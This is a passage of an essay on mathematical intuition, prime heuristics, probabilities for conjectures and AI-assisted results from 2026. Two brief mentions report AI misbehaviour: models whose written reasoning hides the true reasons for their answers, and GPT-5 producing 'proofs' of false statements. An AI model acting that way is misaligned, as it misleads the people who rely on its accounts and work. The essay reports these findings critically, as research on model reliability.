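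The hardest objection to assess is that the machine doesn't understand what it is doing, because there is no agreed sign of understanding. Asking for an explanation isn't a dependable test, since studies cited by He and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning failed to give the true reasons for its answer. Ramanujan could not explain his methods either. Greenblatt checked that success falls as problems get harder, which can expose memorised answers, but a system could pass that check without understanding anything in a fuller sense.

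Aggarwal and colleagues doubt that provers alone count as mathematical intelligences, because research also involves posing questions and inventing concepts. They add that when AI systems have proposed conjectures, experts have usually supplied much of the intuition about which ones would be interesting. Their point concerns how much of mathematics a prover covers. A prover could still have good intuition about finding proofs, just as a chess player with no gift for inventing games can have excellent intuition about chess.

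The word "intuition" fits these systems if it means trained recognition. It also fits the value, a rough estimate of the chance of success. There is no evidence that these systems have insight in Gödel's sense, and the evidence that people have it is not strong either.

A machine's guesses are easier to study than a mathematician's intuition because they are numbers. A mathematician who feels that an approach is promising rarely says how promising. If a program gives a thousand positions a value of 0.4, researchers can count how many of them led to a proof.

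## Judging whether a statement is true before it is proved

Mathematicians can also sometimes attach a numerical estimate to a conjecture. In the best-known method, they treat the prime numbers as if they were randomly distributed and predict what would follow. This is a heuristic argument, which makes a statement plausible without proving it.

### Primes as coin tosses

Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in fourteen. In the 1930s the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér suggested imagining that a weighted coin is tossed for each n and comes up "prime" with probability 1/ln n.

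Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose each number n is prime with chance 1/ln n, independently of the others. Then n and n + 2 are both prime with chance about 1/(ln n)². Adding these chances for n up to one million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs, but the true count is 8,169.

The tosses can't be independent, because if n is odd then n + 2 is odd too. Two unrelated numbers are both odd with chance 1/4, but n and n + 2 are both odd with chance 1/2, so the estimate should double. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate, because two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with chance 4/9, while n and n + 2 both avoid it with chance only 1/3. Every prime gives a correction of this kind.

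| Prime taken into account | Chance that two unrelated numbers both avoid its multiples | Chance that n and n + 2 do | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 6,250 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 12,490 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 9,370 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | 8,780 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | 8,540 |
| all primes | | | 8,250 |

A simple way to estimate how many pairs of primes differ by 2 is to treat each number n as prime with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. This predicts about 6,250 pairs below one million. Hardy and Littlewood published the full correction to this estimate in 1923. It multiplies the estimate by about 1.32, which brings it within one per cent of the true count. Without the correction, the method can fail badly. It also predicts about 6,250 pairs of primes that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3.

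Corrected in this way, the method can justify great confidence. Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Beyond that point, the model predicts more than 10¹⁵ ways to write each even number as a sum of two primes. The chance that a number has none is so small that the total over all larger even numbers is still negligible. A counterexample would mean that the primes follow some pattern nobody has noticed.

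The primes sometimes depart from what Cramér's random model predicts. According to the model, an interval of length (ln x)³ starting at x contains about (ln x)² primes, with hardly any proportional deviation once x is large. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that, however large x gets, some of these intervals contain at least half a per cent too many primes and others contain too few.

The cause can already be seen at 30,030, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13. If k is a multiple of one of those primes, so is 30,030 + k, and therefore every number from 30,032 to 30,046 is composite. In Cramér's model, that would take fifteen independent coin tosses all coming up composite. Maier used products of far more primes. The pattern of multiples just after such a product is always the same, and at certain distances slightly more numbers than usual are divisible by none of the small primes. Andrew Granville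 later rebuilt the model to allow for this, which changed a well-known prediction about the gaps between primes. In Cramér's version, the record gaps near x are about (ln x)² long, and in Granville's they are at least 1.12 times as long.

### Long runs of confirming cases

Checking examples is an obvious way to judge a conjecture, but it has misled people. Carl Friedrich Gauss estimated π(x), the number of primes up to x, by adding up 1/ln t, the approximate chance that a number near t is prime, for t up to x. At one million, the total, li(x), is 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The estimate has been too high at every x anyone has checked, but Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely often. His proof didn't identify any x where this happens.

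Two other conjectures about prime factors also turned out to be false. In 1919, George Pólya suggested that, for every n above 1, at least half the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). In 1897, Franz Mertens studied M(x), a running total over the whole numbers from 1 to x. Each number adds 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number, except that numbers divisible by a square above 1 add nothing. After checking the first 10,000 cases, he conjectured that M(x) always stays within √x of zero.

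| Conjecture | Holds for every x up to | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| π(x) is below li(x) | 10¹⁹ at least | the earliest known stretch is near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ |
| At least half the numbers up to x have an odd number of prime factors | 906,150,256 | 906,150,257 |
| M(x) stays within √x of zero | 10¹⁶ at least | some number with fewer than 10⁴⁰ digits, but nobody knows which |

The gap between li(x) and π(x) has a steady part and a part that fluctuates. The steady part makes li(x) larger, because Gauss's sum in effect counts the primes plus half the squares of primes. π(x) is larger only when the fluctuation outweighs the steady part. Littlewood showed that the fluctuation, relative to the steady part, repeatedly reaches sizes proportional to ln ln ln x, which is 1.3 at 10¹⁹ and only 1.9 at 10³¹⁶. On some plausible assumptions, Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated in 1994 that π(x)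 is larger on about one part in four million of the number line, measured on a logarithmic scale. Pólya's count also has a steady bias, which outweighed its fluctuations until x passed 906 million.

Treating the steps of M(x) as coin tosses was a better guide to Mertens's conjecture than checking examples. After x tosses, the total is typically about √x from zero, and if the tossing never stops, it will eventually exceed √x, 2√x and any other fixed multiple of √x. So the conjecture, which says that M(x) stays within √x of zero, ought to be false. But a total made of coin tosses practically never grows as fast as x^0.51, or any other power above one half. The claim that M(x) eventually stays below each such power is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so by the same reasoning the hypothesis ought to be true.

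Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele refuted Mertens's conjecture in 1985, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026. The coin argument was right both times. Relying on the numerical tables would have given the wrong answer for Mertens, because past the first few hundred cases M(x) had never gone beyond 0.6√x. Specialists had a second reason to doubt Mertens's conjecture, because Albert Ingham had shown in 1942 that it and the Pólya conjecture would both require unlikely numerical coincidences among the zeros of the zeta function, the function the Riemann hypothesis is about.

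Littlewood also doubted the Riemann hypothesis. He wrote in 1962 that he believed it was false and saw no evidence for it, although there was some evidence at the time.

### What specialists expected

Mathematicians seldom record whether they expect an unproved statement to be true. William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled researchers on whether P equals NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. In 2002, 61 of 100 respondents thought the answer was no, 9 thought it was yes and 22 had no opinion. The share answering no rose to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, when it was 99% among those who had thought hard about the problem. The question is still open, so nobody can check whether these answers are right. It is also unclear whether the rise reflects new evidence, because respondents know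 what their colleagues think.

The record of opinion is less complete for the conjectures that AI settled in 2026, but we can compare it with the outcomes. Most people had expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move points around by formulas made of sums and products. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squeezes space near each point. If it is never zero, then close enough to any given point, the map sends different points to different places. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant can always be undone by another polynomial map.

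On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables that he had found with the model Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). The first is immediate. For the second, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the three coordinates are −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the example with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

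Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* defines a conjecture as something that mathematicians believe but have not proved. Belief in the Jacobian conjecture, the one disproved, was mixed. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) quotes Claude as saying that mathematicians were divided, which is weak evidence but agrees with better sources. Harvard's course page *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* quotes a 2015 book saying that mathematicians widely believed the conjecture for two variables and suspected that it was false for more.

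They had reason to treat the cases differently. The Dutch mathematician Arno van den Essen reported in a 1990s survey, *Polynomial Automorphisms and the Jacobian Conjecture*, that a related conjecture had just failed in every dimension above two. The evidence for the Jacobian conjecture was also weaker than it looked. Stuart Wang had proved it in 1980 for formulas of degree at most 2, but other work had shown that the full conjecture reduces to degree 3. Several people had published proofs of the full conjecture that turned out to be wrong.

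*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) confirmed the suspicion that the conjecture is false by showing that counterexamples exist in every dimension above two. The two-variable case is still open.

A mathematician can suspect that a counterexample exists without knowing where to look for one. Van den Essen had worked on the Jacobian Conjecture since 1985, and he recalls being "pleasantly surprised" by the news of Alpöge's counterexample. He then set out to find it without AI. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) explains that it is enough to find a suitable map with one coordinate that factorises. If the map had an inverse, substituting it would turn that coordinate into x, which doesn't factorise. The simplest candidate was x + x²y, or x(1 + xy). A theorem rules this out in two variables,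 and he assumed that extending it to a map in three was too much to hope for. So he started from x + x²y + x³z, took the simplest option at every step, and arrived at Alpöge's map in different coordinates. Replacing y by y − xz then turns x + x²y + x³z into x + x²y, so the extension he had thought too much to hope for does exist.

With hindsight, the search takes a few pages of school algebra. A specialist's sense of what was worth trying seems to have hindered it, although the search is also easier once you know which simple options to take.

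Specialists also leaned the right way on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It says that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, so that neither the matching nor its reverse has a sharp corner or a vertical tangent anywhere. Freedman, Gompf and colleagues (2010), in *Man and machine thinking about the smooth 4-dimensional Poincaré conjecture*, reported that researchers tended to think it false. Many other four-dimensional spaces have several smooth versions, topologists had ruled out only a few of their possible counterexamples, and the usual tool for constructing smooth matchings breaks down in four dimensions.

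In "Man and Machine Thinking about the Smooth 4-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture", Michael Freedman, Robert Gompf, Scott Morrison and Kevin Walker planned to test one family of possible counterexamples to the conjecture. They would compute a quantity that must be zero if the candidate is an ordinary sphere. One calculation took 766 hours and gave zero. Six days after they first posted the paper, Selman Akbulut proved that the whole family was ordinary. The revised version calls the conjecture more plausible than before.

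The conjecture is false, as an internal OpenAI model proved in December 2026. The model's main paper uses Khovanov homology to detect the strange spheres, the same source of invariants that Freedman and colleagues had proposed using. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, a blog post by one of the 2010 authors, describes this approach as following a programme that Morrison had helped to develop. But the proof that Lean checked instead counts objects called nonabelian monopoles, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). These belong to gauge theory, and the 2010 paper had described the standard gauge-theory invariants as ill suited to the problem. The specialists were therefore right that the conjecture was false, but only partly right about how to disprove it.

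Most specialists were wrong about one prominent case, the unit distance problem. They expected the best known arrangement to be essentially optimal, as *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) notes, but an OpenAI model refuted this in May.

### Which conjectures get settled

The problems posed by Paul Erdős are a larger sample than a handful of famous cases for estimating how often mathematicians' guesses are right. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting these problems in early 2023 (Quanta Magazine, 2026). According to Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, mathematicians and machines had resolved 576 of the 1,221 problems in the collection by 17 October 2026. They had proved 336, disproved 139 and settled 101 in some other way.

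Among the statements that came out plainly true or false, 29% were false. Another list, *Lean 4 Formalization Difficulty Assessment*, sorts conjectures by how much mathematics Lean needs before it can express them. In the first four of its five groups, 45 were proved and 23 disproved, or 34% false. Erdős phrased many of his problems as questions, so "disproved" may only mean that the answer was no, and he may have expected that. These figures therefore don't establish that a conjecture has about a 70% chance of being true.

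Counting how many settled conjectures turned out to be true can mislead, because settled conjectures are not a random sample of all conjectures. A single counterexample can refute a general statement, while proving it means covering every case. Suppose that exactly half of 100 conjectures are false, and that over ten years people and machines refute 40 of the false ones but prove only 10 of the true ones. Then 80% of the settled conjectures are false and 80% of the open ones are true, although the real split is even. An old open conjecture has also survived the easy searches for a counterexample, which counts in its favour, but Pólya's conjecture survived for nearly forty years before it was refuted.

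Machines may widen this imbalance. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* sorts most AI results into two kinds: counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and known techniques applied where no expert had thought of using them. Counterexamples also suit machines because they are usually quick to check. In the Erdős collection, Lean has checked 70% of the disproofs and 54% of the proofs. This may be because disproofs are easier to formalise, or only because a larger share of them are recent.

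AI has also proved statements that people expected to be true. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a short proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a statement about networks that had been open for more than half a century. Whether a result counts as a proof or a refutation depends partly on wording. Kakaes, writing for Quanta Magazine, describes how a language model found a "complex structure" on the six-dimensional sphere, after mathematicians had spent decades trying both to find one and to show that none exists. The discovery proves the conjecture that such a structure exists and refutes the conjecture that none does. A single example settles the question however the conjecture is phrased, which helps the machine.

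Some mathematical questions turn out to have no clear yes-or-no answer. Hilbert's list of 1900 began with the continuum hypothesis and the consistency of arithmetic, and the Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) gives the status of both as "It's complicated". Anyone who assigns a probability to a conjecture should allow some chance that it has no clear answer.

### A market in unproved statements

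Ordinary probability theory is hard to apply to conjectures because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to give probability 1 to every theorem that follows from them, including the ones nobody has proved yet. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley published logical induction, an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to statements before it can prove them.

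"Logical Induction" describes a market in which a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. The share's price is treated as the probability that the statement is true. Each day the market sets prices, and a separate program adds newly proved theorems to a public list. The traders are computer programs that must choose their trades within a reasonable amount of computing time (polynomial time).

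Traders can profit from unreasonable prices. If a statement costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents, and one of them must pay a dollar. Prices can also be unreasonable because they ignore a pattern. Suppose the public list confirms one statement after another of the same form, but each still costs 30 cents until its proof appears. A trader can buy a share of one, make 70 cents when the proof appears, and move on to the next.

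A trader exploits a market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it would result from some way of making statements true or false that simple logic and the theorems proved so far do not rule out. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a market exists by constructing one. Their algorithm goes through all possible traders, caps each one's losses, and combines them into a single trader. Each day it looks for prices at which this combined trader has almost nothing to gain. Because the trades must change gradually as prices change, a theorem about continuous functions guarantees that such prices always exist.

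Several results follow from the definition. The price of every statement converges. In a regular series of theorems, the prices approach 1 well before the proofs arrive. If a series of statements looks random to every efficient trader, and one in ten is true, the prices approach 0.1. A statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute always has a price strictly between 0 and 1. If the axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, one such statement is that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so its price never reaches 1, although Lucas thought a person could simply see that it is true.

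All these guarantees concern the long run. The market may assign an absurd probability to any particular conjecture for a million years and still satisfy the definition of a logical inductor, and the algorithm is far too slow to run on a real conjecture. Logical induction shows that reasonable uncertainty about mathematics is a coherent idea, but it doesn't provide a probability for the twin prime conjecture.

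### Presuming independence

In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley started from the kind of reasoning Hardy and Littlewood used. If you know the averages of two quantities but not how the quantities are related, you should estimate the average of their product by multiplying the averages. They called this rule the presumption of independence. In the twin prime calculation, it gives a first estimate of 6,250, which is then corrected using facts about small primes.

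They wanted a program that does this for any quantity. It would take the quantity and a list of arguments and return an estimate, much as a proof checker takes a statement and a proof and reports whether the proof is valid. Unlike the checker's result, the estimate could always change if more arguments were added.

They offered a candidate program for calculations built from additions and multiplications. It tracks the averages of the quantities and the relations among small groups of them at each step, but ignores relations among larger groups. They also listed properties that a good program should have, and knew of no candidate that had them all. The hardest requirement is to resist misleading arguments. For example, someone who mentioned only the prime 2 would raise the twin prime estimate to 12,490, which is further from the truth than the estimate made without any argument.

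Two old problems about powers show that an estimate can be wrong when it leaves out a relevant argument. The first is whether a³ + b³ = c³ has solutions in positive whole numbers. There are about N² pairs with a and b roughly of size N, and neighbouring cubes of that size are about 3N² apart, so we should expect about the same small number of new solutions each time N doubles, and infinitely many altogether. Leonhard Euler showed that there are none. The second problem asks the same about a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. There are about N³ triples, and neighbouring fourth powers are about 4N³ apart, so the estimate again predicts infinitely many solutions. Euler conjectured that there were none here either, but Noam Elkies found infinitely many in 1988. The smallest is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. The presumption of independence gives almost the same estimate for both equations, but its prediction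 is correct only for the second.

Counting conditions and unknowns would have suggested that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture did not exist. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, considers maps given by three polynomials of degree 7 in three variables. Each polynomial has 120 coefficients, so there are 360 to choose. The Jacobian determinant could have degree 18, and 1,329 of its coefficients must vanish for it to be constant. With 1,329 conditions on 360 unknowns, one would expect only trivial solutions, and Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone could have found this one by brute force.

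But the conditions were far from independent. Gao credits David Speyer with a geometric explanation, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve and the cancellations follow from the geometry. Timothy Gowers has suggested as a general principle that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If he is right, an estimate based on independence is reliable only as long as nobody has found the reason, and you can't determine from the estimate whether a reason exists.

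### Can AI systems say how sure they are?

A language model will readily give a probability for a conjecture. To find out whether these probabilities are reliable, researchers would have to record them for many open conjectures and wait for those to be proved or disproved. There doesn't seem to be a published test of this kind.

The nearest thing to a test of this judgment is a benchmark of problems from Bloom's collection. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 significant problems, all open in August 2026, which an AI system must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. A system scores only by settling a problem, so one that thought a conjecture 60% likely but couldn't prove it would score nothing. The benchmark does show that a proper test has become practical. According to Epoch AI, 17 of the problems have been solved since, each after the published training cutoff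 of every model it had evaluated, so the models could not simply have remembered the answers.

Research on easier questions has had mixed results. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format, meaning that answers they rated 80% likely were right about 80% of the time. But those questions had known answers. In 2025 Ivo Petrov and colleagues gave models competition theorems altered to be false. GPT-5, the best model in the study, accepted the false statement and produced a "proof" of it 29% of the time. A mathematician asked to prove something false would also start by trying, but ought to become suspicious.

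Models also learn what mathematicians believe by reading their work. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* reports that Claude, when asked about the Jacobian conjecture two days after the counterexample, insisted that the problem was open and said that opinion was divided. This was a fair summary of the literature, but it didn't help decide who was right. To show that a model has any judgement of its own, a test would have to compare its probabilities with those of specialists, recorded at the same time.

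It would also need many more problems than 17. Suppose a model gives 90% to each of twenty conjectures. About 18 should turn out true if 90% is accurate, and about 14 if the real rate is 70%. Finding 16 true conjectures would fit either rate almost equally well.

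## Finding the idea for a proof

A mathematician who is nearly sure that a statement is true may still have no idea how to prove it. Most proofs depend on one or two steps that even an expert would not routinely try. The rest may be long but is usually familiar work. Until a few years ago, those steps nearly always came from people, and computers helped by calculating examples and, later, by finding patterns in them.

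### Patterns found by machine and explained by people

In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind, working with three university mathematicians, tested whether a neural network could help people find a theorem. One of their subjects was knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot with two kinds of numbers that seemed largely unrelated. Some are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number they calculate from a drawing of the knot. Others, such as a volume, come from the curved geometry that the space around most knots naturally has.

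The team trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric numbers alone. It did much better than guessing, so the geometry had to contain information about the signature. They then varied each input slightly to see how much the output changed. The prediction depended almost entirely on three inputs, all describing the geometry close to the knot. András Juhász and Marc Lackenby of Oxford combined these into one number, the natural slope, which measures roughly how much the geometry twists in one trip along the knot. The natural slope was close to twice the signature.

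The mathematicians conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature never exceeds a fixed multiple of the volume plus a constant. This held for several large collections of knots, but it was false, and they constructed counterexamples themselves. They then proved that the gap is at most a constant times the volume divided by the cube of the injectivity radius, which is small when the geometry nearly pinches shut. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls the network an "intuition pump", which seems fair. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought even that too generous, because ordinary statistics would probably have found the same relationship.

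A year later, a similar method revealed a pattern in elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. For each prime p, number theorists count a curve's solutions modulo p, keeping only the remainders after division by p. The curve y² = x³ + x + 1 has eight solutions modulo 5, and an extra point "at infinity", added by convention, brings the count to nine. The typical count is p + 1, which is 6 here. The difference, 6 − 9 = −3, is the curve's coefficient at 5.

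Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver had trained programs to use these coefficients to guess a curve's rank, which measures how rich its rational solutions are. The programs did surprisingly well. To find out why, Alexey Pozdnyakov, then an undergraduate, averaged the coefficients over thousands of curves of the same rank and similar complexity, and plotted the averages against p. The averages rose and fell in waves, which moved in opposite directions for even and odd ranks. The four named the pattern "murmurations", after flocks of starlings. Anyone with the published tables could have drawn the same plot years earlier. In 2023 Nina Zubrilina, a graduate student at Princeton, proved an exact formula for such waves in modular forms, a family of functions closely related to elliptic curves.

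In both cases the network showed that there was something to explain. People worked out what it was, stated it and proved it.

### Unit distances in the plane

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n pairs. Erdős did better by picking a different distance in the grid and shrinking the grid until that distance became 1. The number 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways:

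4² + 33² = 9² + 32² = 12² + 31² = 23² + 24² = 1,105

Changing signs and swapping coordinates turns these into 32 points at distance √1,105 from the origin. Almost every point in a large grid therefore has 32 others at that distance, which makes about 16n pairs.

The reason is that 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17. If we write the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1, each of these primes splits into a pair of factors, as in 17 = (4 + i)(4 − i). Choosing one factor from each pair and multiplying them gives a number at distance √1,105 from the origin. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to choose, and multiplying each result by 1, −1, i or −i gives 32 points in all. Each new prime that splits this way doubles the count.

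But the primes get larger, so the distance grows and the grid has to grow with it. In Erdős's arrangement, the number of pairs eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n but falls below any power of n above the first, such as n^1.01. He conjectured that no arrangement does better. In 1982 he offered $300 for a proof or disproof, and he later raised the prize to $500. The best upper bound, from 1984, is a constant multiple of n^(4/3).

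In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted the unit distance conjecture. It produced the whole proof in one run, and people then used Codex, another OpenAI system, to improve the writing. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the proof and added individual comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

Erdős had kept the number system fixed and used more and more primes, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems. A small example shows why this helps. In the ordinary grid, eight points lie at distance √17 from the origin, namely (±1, ±4) and (±4, ±1). If we also allow coordinates of the form a + b√2, where a and b are whole numbers, eight more appear: (±3, ±2√2) and (±2√2, ±3). In the larger system the factors 4 + i and 4 − i each split again, so the prime 17 gives two choices instead of one.

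Points with such coordinates can be as close together as we like, because a + b√2 can be as close to zero as we like. To fix this, we make a second version of each point by replacing √2 with −√2, and keep the point only if both versions lie inside a fixed circle. A step of (3, 2√2) becomes (3, −2√2) in the second version, which has the same length. For many points, both versions therefore stay inside the circle after the step, so many pairs remain.

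Adding more irrational numbers gives more pictures, f in general. The number of points and the number of steps of the right length both grow exponentially with f. Suppose that each extra picture multiplies the points by 1,000 and, after allowing for points lost at the edges, doubles each point's neighbours. Then n = 1000^f, and each point has 2^f neighbours, which is about n^0.1. The exponent no longer shrinks to zero as n grows, which refutes the conjecture.

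This could fail because, in larger number systems, the whole numbers tend to spread out and factorisation into primes becomes less and less unique. Both effects usually grow too fast, but Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that there are endless towers of number systems in which their combined effect only multiplies by a bounded factor for each extra picture. Within such a tower one can also arrange for a chosen prime to split completely at every level. The version by Alon and colleagues uses the single prime 101, taken to a very high power, and gets an exponent only 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, though any fixed excess is enough. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Will Sawin, one of the group, soon raised the exponent to 1.014114.

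Sawin also explained why someone could come close to the idea and give up. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one larger number system and let the region grow. This gives exactly Erdős's bound for every choice of system, so nothing suggests that the choice matters or that a sequence of systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of bounded size. He had thought of letting the size increase, but he called it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails and takes a great deal of time to think through.

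### Erdős problem 1196

Another of the 2026 results rests on a short idea. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as with the primes, or 6, 10 and 15. Erdős proved in 1935 that the sum of 1/(a ln a) over the members a is below some fixed limit for every primitive set. Problem 1196, from 1966, is the conjecture that if all the members are large, the sum is at most slightly more than 1.

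In April 2026 Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics and had not yet been to university, solved it with ChatGPT. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that people who had tried the problem began by translating it into probability theory. ChatGPT kept it in terms of whole numbers, but according to Terence Tao, its solution contained an implicit link to probability. That link makes the argument easier to follow, so the outline below uses a random walk.

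1. Every prime power that divides n contributes the logarithm of its prime, and the contributions add up to ln n. For 12, the prime powers are 2, 4 and 3, and ln 2 + ln 2 + ln 3 = ln 12.
2. Start at n and divide by one of these prime powers, choosing each with probability equal to its contribution divided by ln n. From 12, the walk goes to 6 or to 3 with probability 28% each, and to 4 with probability 44%. Repeat from the new number.
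3. Every step leads to a divisor, so one walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set.
4. Imagine a great many walks coming down from very large numbers, spread out so that a share 1/(n ln n) of them passes through each large n. The share that then arrives at a smaller number m, added up over all its multiples, comes to almost exactly 1/(m ln m). The pattern therefore sustains itself.
5. Adding up the walks as they drop below a large number x gives a total close to 1. If every member of a primitive set is above x, the sum of 1/(a ln a) counts the walks that visit the set. No walk counts twice, so the sum is at most slightly more than 1.

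Number theorists have known the identity in step 1 for well over a century. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University, a specialist on primitive sets, compared the result to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention". The proof was simple enough for software to translate into Lean.

### The cheapest network

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Suppose that linking A to B costs 1, B to C costs 2, and A to C costs 3. The link from A to C is unnecessary because cheaper links already join its ends. This rule is enough to find the tree in any network, but it is difficult to do so with few cost comparisons. Since 1926, researchers had been trying to reduce the number of comparisons to a fixed multiple of m, the number of possible links.

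In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan reached this goal with an algorithm that picks about half the links at random and finds the cheapest connections among those, which on average rule out most of the rest. Nobody managed it without randomness, but Bernard Chazelle came very close in 2000. His algorithm's running time is m times a factor that grows but never passes 4 or so in any network that could physically exist. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that is as fast as any possible one, up to a constant factor, but they could not say how fast that is.

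On 23 November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) settled the question in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They describe how to build, without random choices, a set of links that rules out nearly all the others, and they show that a fixed multiple of m comparisons is enough. The 2002 algorithm therefore already ran in linear time. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers say they verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

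Their proof showed that some fixed multiple exists. Before the end of the month, L. Eriksson had shown that 944 comparisons per link are enough, and Zadeh (2026) had cut this to 5.824 in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Zadeh also proved that some networks need more than 1.641 per link. He developed his arguments with ChatGPT and Codex.

This case differs from the unit-distance problem because specialists had been looking in the right direction. The result is a proof that something can always be done, and they had sought such a proof for decades.

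### Elliptic curves of high rank

Machine searches have done less well on the ranks of elliptic curves. The curve y² = x³ − 2 contains the point (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent line there meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), which also has rational coordinates. Drawing more lines through the points already found gives infinitely many rational points. Every rational point on this curve comes from (3, 5) in this way, so the curve has rank 1. A curve that needs two independent starting points has rank 2, and so on.

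Curves of high rank are very rare. Noam Elkies of Harvard found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. According to Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation*, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell of Anthropic announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31 in August 2026, and AI-aided searches have since found thousands more. Three known curves have rank at least 32. Samuel Li, a microchip engineer and amateur number theorist, estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves.

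The searchers chose those curves using a technique due to Elkies, who discovered that slicing a particular surface in the right way gives elliptic curves that already have many independent points. Searchers then look for slices with unusually many solutions modulo small primes, because curves of high rank tend to have more of them. All the new records rely on this technique. Li made a real addition by finding several other surfaces that work about as well as the original, but the method is the same.

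It is still unknown whether ranks have an upper limit. In 2019 Jennifer Park, Bjorn Poonen, John Voight and Melanie Matchett Wood published a heuristic argument that only finitely many curves have rank above 21, which would mean that there is a limit. Blair Butler of the University of Sydney, whose team found one of the rank-32 curves, thinks that a proof either way needs "some kind of genuine new idea". Lewis Combes, who worked with him, had half-expected a new record every week after August, which would have been a sign that someone had an unpublished method for reaching any rank. That did not happen, and he sees no hint that anyone has such a method.

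### Why machines find ideas that people miss

The most common explanation for the successes is that a model has read far more than any mathematician. King describes an old precedent. In 1986 Don Swanson connected papers on fish oil and how easily blood flows with papers on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No publication had linked fish oil to the syndrome, although the evidence was all in print.

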